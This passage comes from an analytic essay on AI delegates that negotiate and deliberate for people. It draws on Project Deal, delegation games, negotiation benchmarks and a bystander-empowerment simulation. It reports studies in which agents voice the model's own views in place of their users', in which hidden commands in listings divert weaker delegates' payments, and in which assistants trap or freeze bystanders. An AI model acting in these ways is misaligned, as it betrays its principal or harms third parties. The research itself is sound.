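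A small working version already exists. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes, then joins discussions on a schedule, often without the user knowing. In each discussion, it writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks proposed statements, some of them written by other agents. A voting rule picks the statement that does best in the rankings. At the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

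The agents tended to sound alike. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, while opinions written after an interview on the specific topic averaged 0.649. The interview group had only 33 opinions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In the worst case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the model's own view of a topic instead of the user's.

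If that is right, an assembly could give every citizen an equal vote, and the same model could still cast most of the votes. Using different models may not solve the problem. The agents that some users brought from outside the site presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were just as similar, at 0.747. This weakens the hope that competition between suppliers would give people substantially different delegates.

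Users also rarely intervened. Of 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted opinions, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied, but the low number fits at least as well with their not having looked at the opinions.

The winning statements were also vague. Low and colleagues had two AI judges rate how easily a policymaker could act on them, from 1 for pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. The statements averaged 2.2 from one judge and 1.5 from the other. Statements from a single AI that read all the opinions and was told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed about whether the agents would accept the single AI's statements. Choosing on the agents' behalf, one judge preferred them to a plain summary in 26 per cent of comparisons and the other in 87 per cent, so I doubt that either was a reliable guide to what the human users wanted.

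The commenter who proposed the assembly thinks it would work only if the government, or some well-meaning dominant AI, banned everyone else from using AI freely. Otherwise rich people would buy more and faster AIs, reckless people would let theirs run unsupervised, and both would pull ahead of the assembly. A government able to enforce this ban would control every citizen's delegate and face no private rival. If that government were already on its citizens' side, as Kulveit wants, the assembly could help keep it there, but a government that wasn't could use the assembly to speak in all their names.

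### Loyal delegates in an arms race

Even perfectly loyal delegates of equal strength can leave everyone worse off. One of Greenblatt's readers predicted that giving everybody an AI would lead to vast coordination problems and probably to war. The reader added that 2 to 4 per cent of people are sociopaths, whose delegates would presumably serve them just as loyally. Duvenaud's question about neighbouring states with AI diplomats raises the same worry even if nobody is a sociopath.

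*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models delegation mathematically. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent. The agents choose all the actions, and the outcome affects the principals too. Every combination of actions gives each agent and each principal a payoff, and an agent's payoff may differ from its principal's. If a passenger wants the scenic coast road and her self-driving car prefers the motorway, that is a failure of control. A failure of cooperation can occur even when each car has the same preferences as its passenger.

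In their example, two cars can each take a motorway worth 6 or a coast road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the coast road. A car whose rival takes the motorway gets 3 by joining it and 2 by taking the coast road. If the rival takes the coast road, the car gets 6 on the motorway and 0 on the coast road. Both cars therefore take the motorway and get 3 each, although they would average 4 if one took the coast road.

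The loss here is modest, but Sourbut and colleagues prove that it can be nearly total. They measure the loss as the gap between the best available average payoff and the one the agents reach, divided by the gap between the average of the players' highest possible payoffs and the average of their lowest. Even with just two agents and two choices, the loss can come as close to 100 per cent as you like, although each agent shares its principal's preferences perfectly and plays perfectly.

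For example, two neighbouring countries could end up in an arms race. Each gets €10 billion a year from peaceful trade, and either can build missiles for €8 billion a year. A country that builds them alone can extort the neighbour's whole €10 billion. If both build them, neither can extort anything, but both still pay for the missiles. Each country has an AI diplomat that wants exactly what its citizens want, which here is money. The table gives the two countries' payoffs in billions of euros a year, with the first country's payoff first.

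| | Second country refrains | Second country builds |
|---|---|---|
| **First country refrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **First country builds** | 12, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the neighbour refrains, building earns 12 and refraining earns 10. If the neighbour builds, building earns 2 and refraining earns nothing. So each diplomat recommends missiles, and the countries end up with 2 each when they could have had 10 each. By the measure above, the loss is 8 out of 12, or two thirds. If the missiles cost €9.9 billion, both countries would still build them, and the loss would rise to 98 per cent.

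Cleverer diplomats would face the same payoffs and reach the same conclusion faster. The countries need a way to make promises that the other side can rely on. Each could deposit €3 billion with a bank in a third country and forfeit it if inspectors found missiles. Building alone would then earn a country €9 billion instead of €12 billion, which is less than the €10 billion it would earn if both refrained. If its neighbour built, a country would lose €1 billion by building too and nothing by refraining. Neither country would have a reason to build, so neither would lose its deposit.

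This works only if the inspectors can find missiles and neither country can bully the bank. AI might help with the inspections. The Intelligence Curse describes AI auditors that could examine secret information and report whether a country was complying with an arms-control treaty, without revealing the secrets. Both governments would still have to agree on the auditor and believe that nobody had tampered with it.

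The countries might also cooperate without a bank, because they meet every year. If each diplomat refrains until the other builds, and then builds every year, a country that cheats gains €2 billion in the first year and loses €8 billion every year after that. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses this kind of reasoning to argue that the heads of a few governments and AI companies could avoid disempowering themselves. There aren't many of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI can help them coordinate.

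I find this persuasive for rivalries that never end. It fails if one year's lead is decisive. If the first country's missiles could disarm the second for good, the cheat would collect its €12 billion every year and never face retaliation. A race to build the most powerful AI may be like that, since whoever gets far enough ahead might be able to stop the others from catching up. The argument also gets weaker as the number of players grows, because two governments can watch each other more easily than millions of delegates can.

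Sourbut and colleagues represent the ability to cooperate by a number between 0 and 1. In the table, agents with a 0 might do no better than the arms race, which gives an average of 2, while agents with a half would be sure of at least 6 and agents with a 1 would reach the peaceful 10. The number summarises how well the agents cooperate but doesn't explain how they came to do so. One of Kulveit's commenters believes that delegates with shared values could coordinate much better than human negotiators do. That may be true, but coordination is easier among people who share values.

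Developers could train AI systems to cooperate, though ordinary training may make them less cooperative. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which pairs of language models play games similar to the arms race. Models trained separately to pursue their own objectives became greedy, though nobody intended this. Models trained with another method, AdAlign, cooperated but punished greedy opponents, much like the diplomats who retaliate. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, warn that competitive pressure may make AI assistants more aggressive once people use them widely.

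Mandatory interoperability could add to that pressure. A customer choosing between two delegates will be tempted by the one that gets him more money, and a firm with full access to a model's weights can train it to get more. The customer might do better if everybody's delegate were a little more generous, but he can only choose his own.

Successful cooperation also doesn't guarantee a fair result. Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfectly loyal, capable and cooperative agents reach an outcome where no principal could do better without another doing worse. They had expected the best total outcome for the principals, but couldn't prove it because the agents may give some principals' interests more weight than others'. In the arms race example, the two countries have €20 billion a year to divide if they make peace. They could take €10 billion each, or the first country's diplomat could demand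 €17 billion and threaten to build missiles otherwise. The second country would still gain by accepting the remaining €3 billion, because it would get only €2 billion without a deal. It may have to settle for that if its diplomat is the weaker negotiator.

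## Project Deal: when one side has the better negotiator

The most direct evidence of what people lose by having a weaker negotiator comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026). It describes a week-long market in second-hand goods that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran in December 2025 for 69 volunteers from its San Francisco office. AI delegates, some more capable than others, did all the haggling, buying and selling.

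Each volunteer had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their delegate to behave. Their answers became the delegate's instructions. The delegates then posted listings on Slack, made offers and closed deals without asking the volunteers for approval. One man's delegate bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. Anthropic says it doesn't think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

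Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people, goods and instructions. In two of the markets, every delegate ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning people would swap the goods afterwards. The volunteers didn't know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey about all four.

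In the real market, the delegates made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total.

### What the better model was worth

Project Deal ran its market four times, which made it possible to compare the prices Opus and Haiku got for the same item. Comparing their sales of different items would prove little, because the people who drew Opus might have owned nicer things. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when its owner had Opus and $35 when she had Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and several bidders pushed the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and a buyer talked it down. Another seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was.

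Most differences were smaller. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of what a person gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Effect of having Opus | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received when selling | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
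| Price paid when buying | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Deals completed | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

Across the four markets, the median price was $12 and the mean was $20.05, so a couple of dollars is a substantial part of a typical deal. Two extra deals also matter, because the average volunteer took part in only about five of the 186 deals in the real market.

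The price estimates could still exaggerate how well Opus haggles. Anthropic points out that the delegates chose whom to deal with, so Opus may have found better opportunities. If it found a colleague who badly wanted a bike, the high price would look like bargaining skill. The seller benefits either way, but if Opus's edge comes partly from finding better deals, a person with Haiku might be able to close some of the gap by telling it where to look.

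When an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer, the average price was $24.18, against $18.63 when both sides had Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 in the table, but it calls for more caution. The averages cover whatever goods changed hands, and the Haiku buyers may have bought more expensive things.

The setting was also unusually friendly. The volunteers were colleagues at the company that developed all the delegates, and one asked his delegate to make sure people thought of him as "nice and not a haggler". No one's livelihood depended on the result. A landlord's or car dealer's AI would presumably bargain harder, and a weak delegate might then lose more than it did here.

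### From one purchase to a year's spending

A Haiku buyer paid $2.45 more than an Opus buyer would have, or about 12 per cent of the mean price. A household whose delegate made ten such purchases a week would pay about $1,270 extra a year, on purchases worth about $10,400.

The effect is larger for someone who trades for a living. Suppose a woman with a strong delegate buys old lamps for $20 and resells them for $25. With a weak delegate on both deals, she would buy at $22.45 and sell at $22.32, turning her $5 profit on each lamp into a 13-cent loss.

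The same surcharge can also wipe out what a family saves each year. A family that takes home $40,000 a year and spends $36,000 has $4,000 to invest. If it paid 12 per cent more for everything, it would need another $4,300 to live as before, and would have nothing left to put into the flexible influence that strategy-stealing requires. This is an extreme case at present, because most shops charge everyone the same price, but it would become more realistic if sellers' AIs began to quote each customer a different price.

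It is also unclear whether the 12 per cent carries over to expensive goods. On a $20,000 car, a weak delegate would cost its principal $2.45 if it loses a fixed sum on each deal, or about $2,400 if it loses a fixed share of the price. The ruby and the bike suggest that the loss grows with the price, but Anthropic chose them as illustrations, so they may not be typical.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, tested more expensive goods. They had nine language models bargain over real electronics, vehicles and property in simulated sales. The baseline was the prices that DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, reached when it bargained with itself. Weaker models bargaining against DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2 per cent more as buyers and earned 7 to 14 per cent less as sellers. The average price was about $1.4 million, presumably because of the property, so an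 extra 2 per cent cost a buyer nearly $30,000.

These figures rest on 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed, and the models are now old. Still, the buyers' loss is far below 12 per cent. One possible reason is that both sides in the simulation knew the item's normal retail price, whereas a used ruby in an office market has none. If knowing that price helped weak buyers judge offers, publishing prices would protect people with poor delegates even if the delegates didn't improve.

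### Did the losers notice?

The volunteers rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other also ranked their results from each. Of these, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice.

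The comparison was easier for the volunteers than it would be for real customers, because the survey showed them the results of all four markets. Someone who buys a bike through a delegate sees only one bike and one price. Not knowing which model had done what also helped the volunteers, who might otherwise have rated Haiku lower because of its reputation.

The evidence is weaker than the nearly identical fairness scores make it look. With only 28 people, the split would have had to be about 20 to 8 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference for Opus. People were also ranking whole collections of goods, so someone might have noticed that Haiku overpaid for a snowboard and still preferred that result because she wanted the snowboard. If the two ends of the fairness scale meant that a deal favored the buyer or the seller, and a Haiku user paid too much for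 one item and charged too little for another, her ratings of the two deals would pull the average in opposite directions.

A negotiating competition run from MIT gives some idea of when the other side does notice. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then held about 120,000 negotiations with one another over things like a chair, a lease and a job offer. Afterwards, each AI rated what the other had been like to deal with. The AI that won the most for itself did so by tricking its opponents into revealing their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4 per cent on their ratings.

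The overall winner prepared thoroughly before each negotiation. It ranked above about 93 per cent of entries in how much it claimed for itself, and above about 97 per cent in how much its opponents liked it. They may have had good reason to like it, because it was also one of the best at finding terms that benefited both sides, which left more to share. But their approval is weak evidence that they got a good share. The opponents who rated it were AIs, although human and AI ratings in the competition were moderately correlated.

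As with loyalty, competition between suppliers won't do much to improve bargaining skill if customers can't recognise it. A company could move its customers to a smaller model to save money, and few would know they had reason to complain. In a comparison where only quality differed, 11 of the 28 people would have picked the cheaper product's results.

### Instructions and patience

In Project Deal, better instructions didn't make up for a weaker model. One volunteer told his delegate to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", and others asked for aggressive tactics too. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had also told Claude to start by asking for about $26 more. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The delegates could follow instructions about style, and one haggled all week as a heartbroken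 cowboy at its principal's request.

In the MIT competition, every negotiator ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the considerable differences between them came from their instructions. Negotiators with friendlier instructions reached more deals. Within those deals, friendly negotiators took a smaller share and domineering ones took a larger share.

The two results are compatible. The competitors had days to test and rewrite their instructions, while a volunteer at Anthropic made a remark or two in a short interview. Each competitor's entry also bargained about 200 times, which makes a modest effect much easier to detect than in a market where people averaged five deals. Anthropic acknowledges some tension between its result and an experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people wrote the instructions themselves. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025)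 summarises that experiment as finding that results varied more when those people's AI negotiators bargained with one another than when people did. Skill at instructing a delegate may therefore become another source of inequality, in addition to differences between models.

In a later study, instructions setting how much each side lost from delay had a very large effect on how they split the gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer and a seller bargained over the quantity and price of a product. After each round of delay, a deal kept 90 per cent of its value for a patient negotiator and 40 per cent for an impatient one, and both sides knew these figures. When the companies' best models bargained with one another, a patient buyer facing an impatient seller took 81 per cent of the gains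 on average, compared with 46 per cent for an impatient buyer facing a patient seller. These patience settings explained about 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce.

The principal can choose what to tell the delegate. When each round of delay really left a seller with 70 per cent of the value, seven of the nine models did best on average if they were told the figure was 90 per cent. This advantage might not last in a real market, where the other side would have reasons to doubt such a claim.

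A person's circumstances also limit how far a bluff can go. A man who needs to sell his van by Friday to pay the rent can tell his delegate to act as if he has all month, but if the buyer waits until Saturday, the man can't pay his rent. A dealer with ten other vans doesn't have to bluff. Giving both the same model wouldn't remove this difference.

### Whether better models close the gap

Project Deal compared two models at one moment, so it can't show whether the gap between a strong and a weak delegate grows or shrinks as both improve. Other experiments suggest that outright blunders become rare with stronger models. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B spent more than its principal's budget in about 12 per cent of cases, while the stronger models stayed below 3 per cent. The problem was worst for buyers with low budgets. Some weaker models with large budgets revealed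 them to the seller and paid more than the retail price. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and none for the best group.

Stronger models also tend to be better at resisting trickery. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI delegates ordered meals from restaurants or hired contractors. Some businesses inserted fake awards into their descriptions, or hidden commands telling the customer's delegate to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but with several weaker models, the hidden commands often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

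A delegate good enough to avoid disasters can still get the smaller share of the gains. In Liang and Xu's experiment, two models from the same developer negotiated with each other, and swapping their sides moved about 17 per cent of the gains from one side to the other. Strong models from different developers also split the gains unevenly, and the split moved by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which model was selling. Alibaba's best model was highly capable by other measures but kept only 27 per cent of the gains as a seller, the worst result among the three developers' leading models. Someone who buys the model at the top of a general ranking may therefore get a mediocre negotiator. Anthropic's result can't show these differences between developers, because Opus and Haiku are both Anthropic models.

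Newer models still differ widely in negotiating skill. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models buy stock from simulated suppliers and measured how much of the available price range each model won. Accepting the supplier's opening price would have scored 0.50. The weakest model, Kimi K2.6, scored 0.596 and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.811, so Kimi's improvement over the opening price was less than a third of Claude's.

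More information doesn't necessarily help the weaker side catch up. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini both received details about how urgently the other party wanted a deal and how it tended to bargain, but the gap between their results stayed about the same. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing even when its instructions included the worst price the other side would accept.

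Negotiating skill also has no obvious level beyond which more of it stops helping. *PieArena* (2026), a test based on business-school negotiation cases, gets harder as the opponent gets better. A delegate that could beat every rival on the market last year may face a much stronger one today. The stronger side doesn't have to use a larger language model. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026), language models lost most comparisons with the two strongest negotiators that weren't language models, in a simulated market with scarce goods. Such specialised programs usually need less computing than a language model, so a tenants' association might be able to run one as easily as a landlord.

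The prices each side would accept limit how much a skilled negotiator can win in a sale. If a seller won't take less than $40 for a bike and a buyer won't pay more than $60, even a superhuman negotiator can gain only $20. If another seller offers the same bike for $45, a buyer who knows about it has no reason to pay more than that, so the most she can lose to a better negotiator falls to $5. Competition between sellers should protect people with weak delegates more than almost any improvement in the delegates' bargaining.

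Delegates have to compare offers for this to work, and in Bansal and colleagues' market they often didn't. They chose the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 per cent of cases and almost never chose the third. A business gained more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, the newer model. Later models may compare more offers, which should shrink the better negotiator's advantage for ordinary goods sold by many businesses. That advantage could easily stay large for a wage, a divorce settlement or an arms treaty, where the range of acceptable deals is wide and there is nobody else to deal with.

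### Protecting the weaker side

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish between whether people have AI delegates, how good the delegates are and how many each person can deploy. Every volunteer in Project Deal had one delegate, so only quality varied. But a property company could send a thousand delegates to contact every seller in a city on the same morning, and a family's single delegate would arrive after the best houses had gone, however well it bargained.

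*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies that other researchers have suggested. The first is a basic delegate service for everybody. Judging by Liang and Xu's figures, a decent basic model would prevent most loss-making contracts, but a stronger model would still take more of the gains. The second is a system of credentials that lets delegates deal only with others of similar ability. This might work in a flea market, where a person with a modest delegate can find plenty of sellers with similar ones. It wouldn't help a tenant whose town has one large landlord, unless the landlord had to use a weaker delegate.

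A consumer organisation could use Anthropic's method to check how the choice of model affects price. It could send test buyers to the same seller with identical instructions but different models, and publish what each one paid. This would give people a comparison they can't get from a single purchase. Sellers might try to recognise the test buyers and treat them better, so the organisation would have to make them look like ordinary customers.

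A weak delegate may also be better than what its principal has now. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* points out that online platforms have enormous power over their users, and that AI delegates could reduce it. Someone who currently accepts whatever terms a platform sets could gain from a mediocre delegate that compares several platforms, even if a richer customer's delegate gets a better price from each of them.

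## People without a delegate

Even a mediocre delegate is on its principal's side. Someone without one depends on how other people's delegates treat him, and they may treat him badly without anyone intending it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager. Her team find it harder and harder to meet, but the assistant works only for her, and by that standard it is doing well.

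People in the team's position are bystanders. Yang and colleagues built a simulation to measure how often an assistant that helps one person takes control away from another.

### A user and a bystander on a grid

The simulation takes place on a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. Two simulated people, the user and the bystander, each head for a goal square. Whoever reaches a goal scores a point, and a new goal appears somewhere else. Nobody can walk through a box, but the assistant can move boxes. The program that generated the layouts put some boxes next to the user at the start so that she needed help.

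Yang and colleagues wanted to know how much control the bystander had, whatever his goal happened to be. They used a measure called empowerment:

E(s) = I(A; S′ | s)

Here s is the current situation, A is what the person does over the next three steps, and S′ is the situation after them. I is mutual information, or how much knowing his actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about the result. Suppose he takes a single step in a random direction. If all four directions are open, his choice determines which of four squares he reaches, and his empowerment is 2 bits. If walls block two of the directions, half of his choices leave him where he was, and his empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If boxes surround him, nothing he does changes the result, and his empowerment is zero.

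They added up the bystander's empowerment over 50 steps, counting later steps slightly less, and compared the total with the total when the assistant acted at random. If his total was lower with the trained assistant, they counted him as disempowered by it.

Yang and colleagues trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing anybody's goal, and others to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Neither objective gave the bystander any weight. The team tried both objectives at four levels of assistant ability, with a separate set of 100 random layouts for each level. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

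| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The rates don't rise steadily with ability. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment did less damage when it could move any box, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. The choice of objective mattered little for the weaker assistants but a great deal for the strongest. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze him to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistant already assumed that he would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing him.

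The 43 to 61 per cent in the first two rows may not mean much. The definition above counts any drop in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance might score around 50 per cent. The 96 per cent is far enough above that to be meaningful.

Bystanders lost out in several ways. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner where the user's goals never appeared. The assistant could have freed him at any time, but it gained nothing by doing so and left him there.

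Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose empowerment. An action is a trade-off if it gives the user more control, and the bystander less, than a randomly acting assistant would have given them. Suppose the trained assistant makes 30 more trade-offs than the random one, each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 2 units, and its other actions restore at most 50 units in total. The bystander then ends up at least 10 units worse off. In general, he loses if ηδ > ε, where η is the number of extra trade-offs, δ is the least he loses from each one, and ε is the most he can gain elsewhere. This is simple arithmetic, but it explains why the same layout can be harmless under one objective and harmful under another. A cramped layout makes trade-offs possible, and the objective determines how often the assistant makes them.

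The experiments used a small grid, which is far simpler than an economy. Real bystanders would complain or change their habits, which the simulated ones could not do. The simulated bystander never had an assistant of his own, so the experiments don't show that one would have protected him.

### Who the bystanders are

The largest group is people who aren't online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion don't. In high-income countries 93 per cent of people use it, compared with 32 per cent in low-income countries. Only about 3 per cent of the world's population, some 250 million people, live out of range of a 3G or faster network, so most people who are offline are held back by something other than coverage. In low-income countries, only 57 per cent of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone. In the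 least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1 per cent of average income, compared with a widely used target of 2 per cent. A farmer there may sell his maize without knowing that the trader buying it has a delegate that checks prices in six towns every morning.

Other people are online but can't pay for the best models. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving everyone in this country free access to ChatGPT Plus* put the price of ChatGPT Plus, the first paid tier, at $20 a month in May 2026. That is nearly a quarter of the income of someone who earns $1,000 a year. Even in South Korea, a rich country, 21 million of the 23 million people who have used generative AI use free, lower-tier models, according to official figures in The Korea Times' *Korean firms to unveil AI service developed under gov't project* (2026). Many of them may be content with those models. Sharp and colleagues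 expect the same pattern for AI agents, with broad access to basic ones and continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

Money doesn't always buy access to powerful AI. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. A hospital outside the group can't use them to search its own systems for weaknesses, however much it offers to pay. But attackers can't buy them either, so giving everyone the same access could leave the hospital worse off. For now, it depends on the testers to fix the software it uses.

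Some people have problems that access to a delegate wouldn't solve. A four-year-old can't tell a delegate what she wants for the next twenty years, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to tell it what they want today. Others could instruct one if it understood their language or were easier to use. Some people will refuse one for ethical or practical reasons. Sharp and colleagues warn that if governments design public services around AI agents, citizens without one may be at a disadvantage. That would include people who refused on principle.

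People not yet born can't have a delegate in the ordinary sense, because they have no wishes for it to carry out. They will still have to live with what today's delegates agree about groundwater, public debt or land ownership.

### A delegate at public expense

South Korea is about to provide something close to a public delegate. Its government plans to launch a free service called AI for All on 15 December 2026, according to CNA's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says*. *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026) describes a chatbot without usage limits and an agent that helps people find and apply for public services. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent will file applications as well as find benefits, and that the programme runs until 2030. The free versions of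 foreign chatbots, by contrast, have strict limits, and their owners can raise prices or withdraw them.

This is cheap. The Korea Times reports that the government will add 250 billion won (about $184 million) from next year, including the cost of about 2,000 AI chips. That is about $3.50 for each of the country's 52 million residents, although the companies building the service presumably bear some of the cost. People who already pay for a better delegate pay a little tax towards the service and lose part of their advantage over those who had none.

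The target, however, is 5 million monthly users, about a tenth of the population. One of the companies, Kakao, hopes for 30 million by 2030. A free delegate is available to everybody, but people still have to find out about it, trust it and learn to use it.

The science minister told the cabinet that the service would be almost 90 per cent as good as some paid foreign ones. That gap might not matter on a benefits form, but in a negotiation it could mean worse prices, as in Project Deal. The service also seems built mainly for dealing with the state. An agent that finds a widow a housing benefit she didn't know about is a great help, but she may want one that the government doesn't provide when she disputes her tax bill.

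President Lee Jae Myung has suggested paying users a "data dividend" for records of how they use AI. Poorer users would have the most reason to accept, so they might end up with delegates that keep fewer of their secrets. Lee has also proposed vouchers, which *Coreea de Sud oferă inteligență artificială gratuită populației* describes as a way to let citizens choose their AI service and make Korean companies compete. Vouchers would let the widow take her tax dispute to another supplier. They would also reduce the danger that a government becomes locked into a single provider, which Sharp and colleagues raise.

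Malta chose to give people a commercial product, ChatGPT Plus. TechRadar reports that the country's roughly 575,000 people can have it free for a year if they complete a course developed by the University of Malta. If everyone took up the offer, it would cost $138 million at the list price, though OpenAI may well have charged less. The course should help people who are nervous about AI, but the requirement excludes anyone who can't finish it, and these are often the people who most need help with forms. Unless the government extends the offer, users will have to pay after a year or give up a service they have come to rely on.

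A public delegate would survive competition because taxes pay for it, but it could become less useful. If a landlord's AI improves every few months and the tenant's public one stays at its 2026 level, the tenant is soon badly outmatched. The government would have to keep upgrading the public delegate, and voters who have private ones might not want to pay for that. Sharp and colleagues discuss a stronger principle, universal basic agency, which would entitle everyone to a useful agent, even if others have better ones. As AI gets cheaper, this should become easier to afford. But an agent also needs connections to banks, shops and databases, and the companies that control those can still keep it out.

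Public delegates are likely to come last to the countries where most people without a delegate live. South Korea can reach its citizens through their phones, but a government whose citizens can't afford mobile data would have to pay for the data and perhaps the phones as well.

### Delegates that count effects on others

Developers could instead make every delegate give some weight to the people around it. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and tested it on 110 layouts in which a person had to pick up a key before entering the goal. An assistant devoted to the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The assistant with the joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also scored more points,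 but the user scored significantly fewer.

How much the user gives up depends on the weight her assistant gives to bystanders. Suppose a manager's assistant can book a room at ten o'clock or at four. The ten o'clock slot is worth 5 to her, but her colleagues lose 8. The four o'clock slot is worth 3 to her, and her colleagues lose nothing. If the assistant gives her colleagues' losses a weight of w, it will book the earlier slot only if 5 − 8w > 3, or w < 1/4. Any higher weight protects the colleagues and leaves the manager worse off by 2. Yang and colleagues used equal weights and acknowledge that there is no established way to choose them.

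Competition would push down the weight that assistants give to bystanders' interests. The manager sees her own calendar but not her colleagues' difficulties, so she will tend to prefer a supplier whose assistant gets her the ten o'clock slot. Under Greenblatt's mandatory interoperability, another firm could easily retrain the assistant with a weight of zero. A legal minimum would remove suppliers' incentive to compete by lowering the weight, much as safety rules stop car makers from competing by making cars more dangerous to pedestrians. Regulators would have to test for it in situations with real people, and an assistant that knows nothing about a bystander's options can't protect that person. This becomes very difficult with thousands of bystanders.

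A delegate of this kind also departs from the delegate argument. If the manager wants the earlier slot and her assistant gives it up for her colleagues' sake, the assistant is no longer fully intent-aligned with her. Her colleagues are safer because of a rule about how delegates must treat people they don't represent. The rule's great advantage is that those people, who may be offline or want nothing to do with AI, don't have to do anything. They would still need a way to reach officials and shops directly, such as a staffed counter or a telephone line.

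Bystanders might get some protection even from a delegate that gives them no weight. One such assistant, which maximised the user's empowerment, disempowered bystanders far less often than the assistant that inferred the user's goal when both could freeze them. But someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon on Friday wants the flight, and may not be satisfied with a delegate that concentrates on keeping her options open.

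### Guardians

Children and people with severe dementia need someone else to instruct a delegate for them. Suppose the parents of an eight-year-old girl are divorcing, and each has a loyal delegate. The delegates quickly agree on a division of the house and a plan that has her travelling 400 kilometres every weekend. Both parents find this acceptable, and nobody in the negotiation represents her. A court could appoint a guardian for her, with his own delegate, access to the same documents and the power to object. The parents would pay his fee and might have to give up part of a bargain that suited them both.

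The agency problem is acute in guardianship. The girl can't compare her guardian with others or dismiss him, so competition between guardians serves whoever appoints them. If courts pay a flat fee, the firm that spends least on each child makes the most money, so she may get the cheapest model available. Judges would have to check a sample of cases, and they could use AI to read far more files than they can now.

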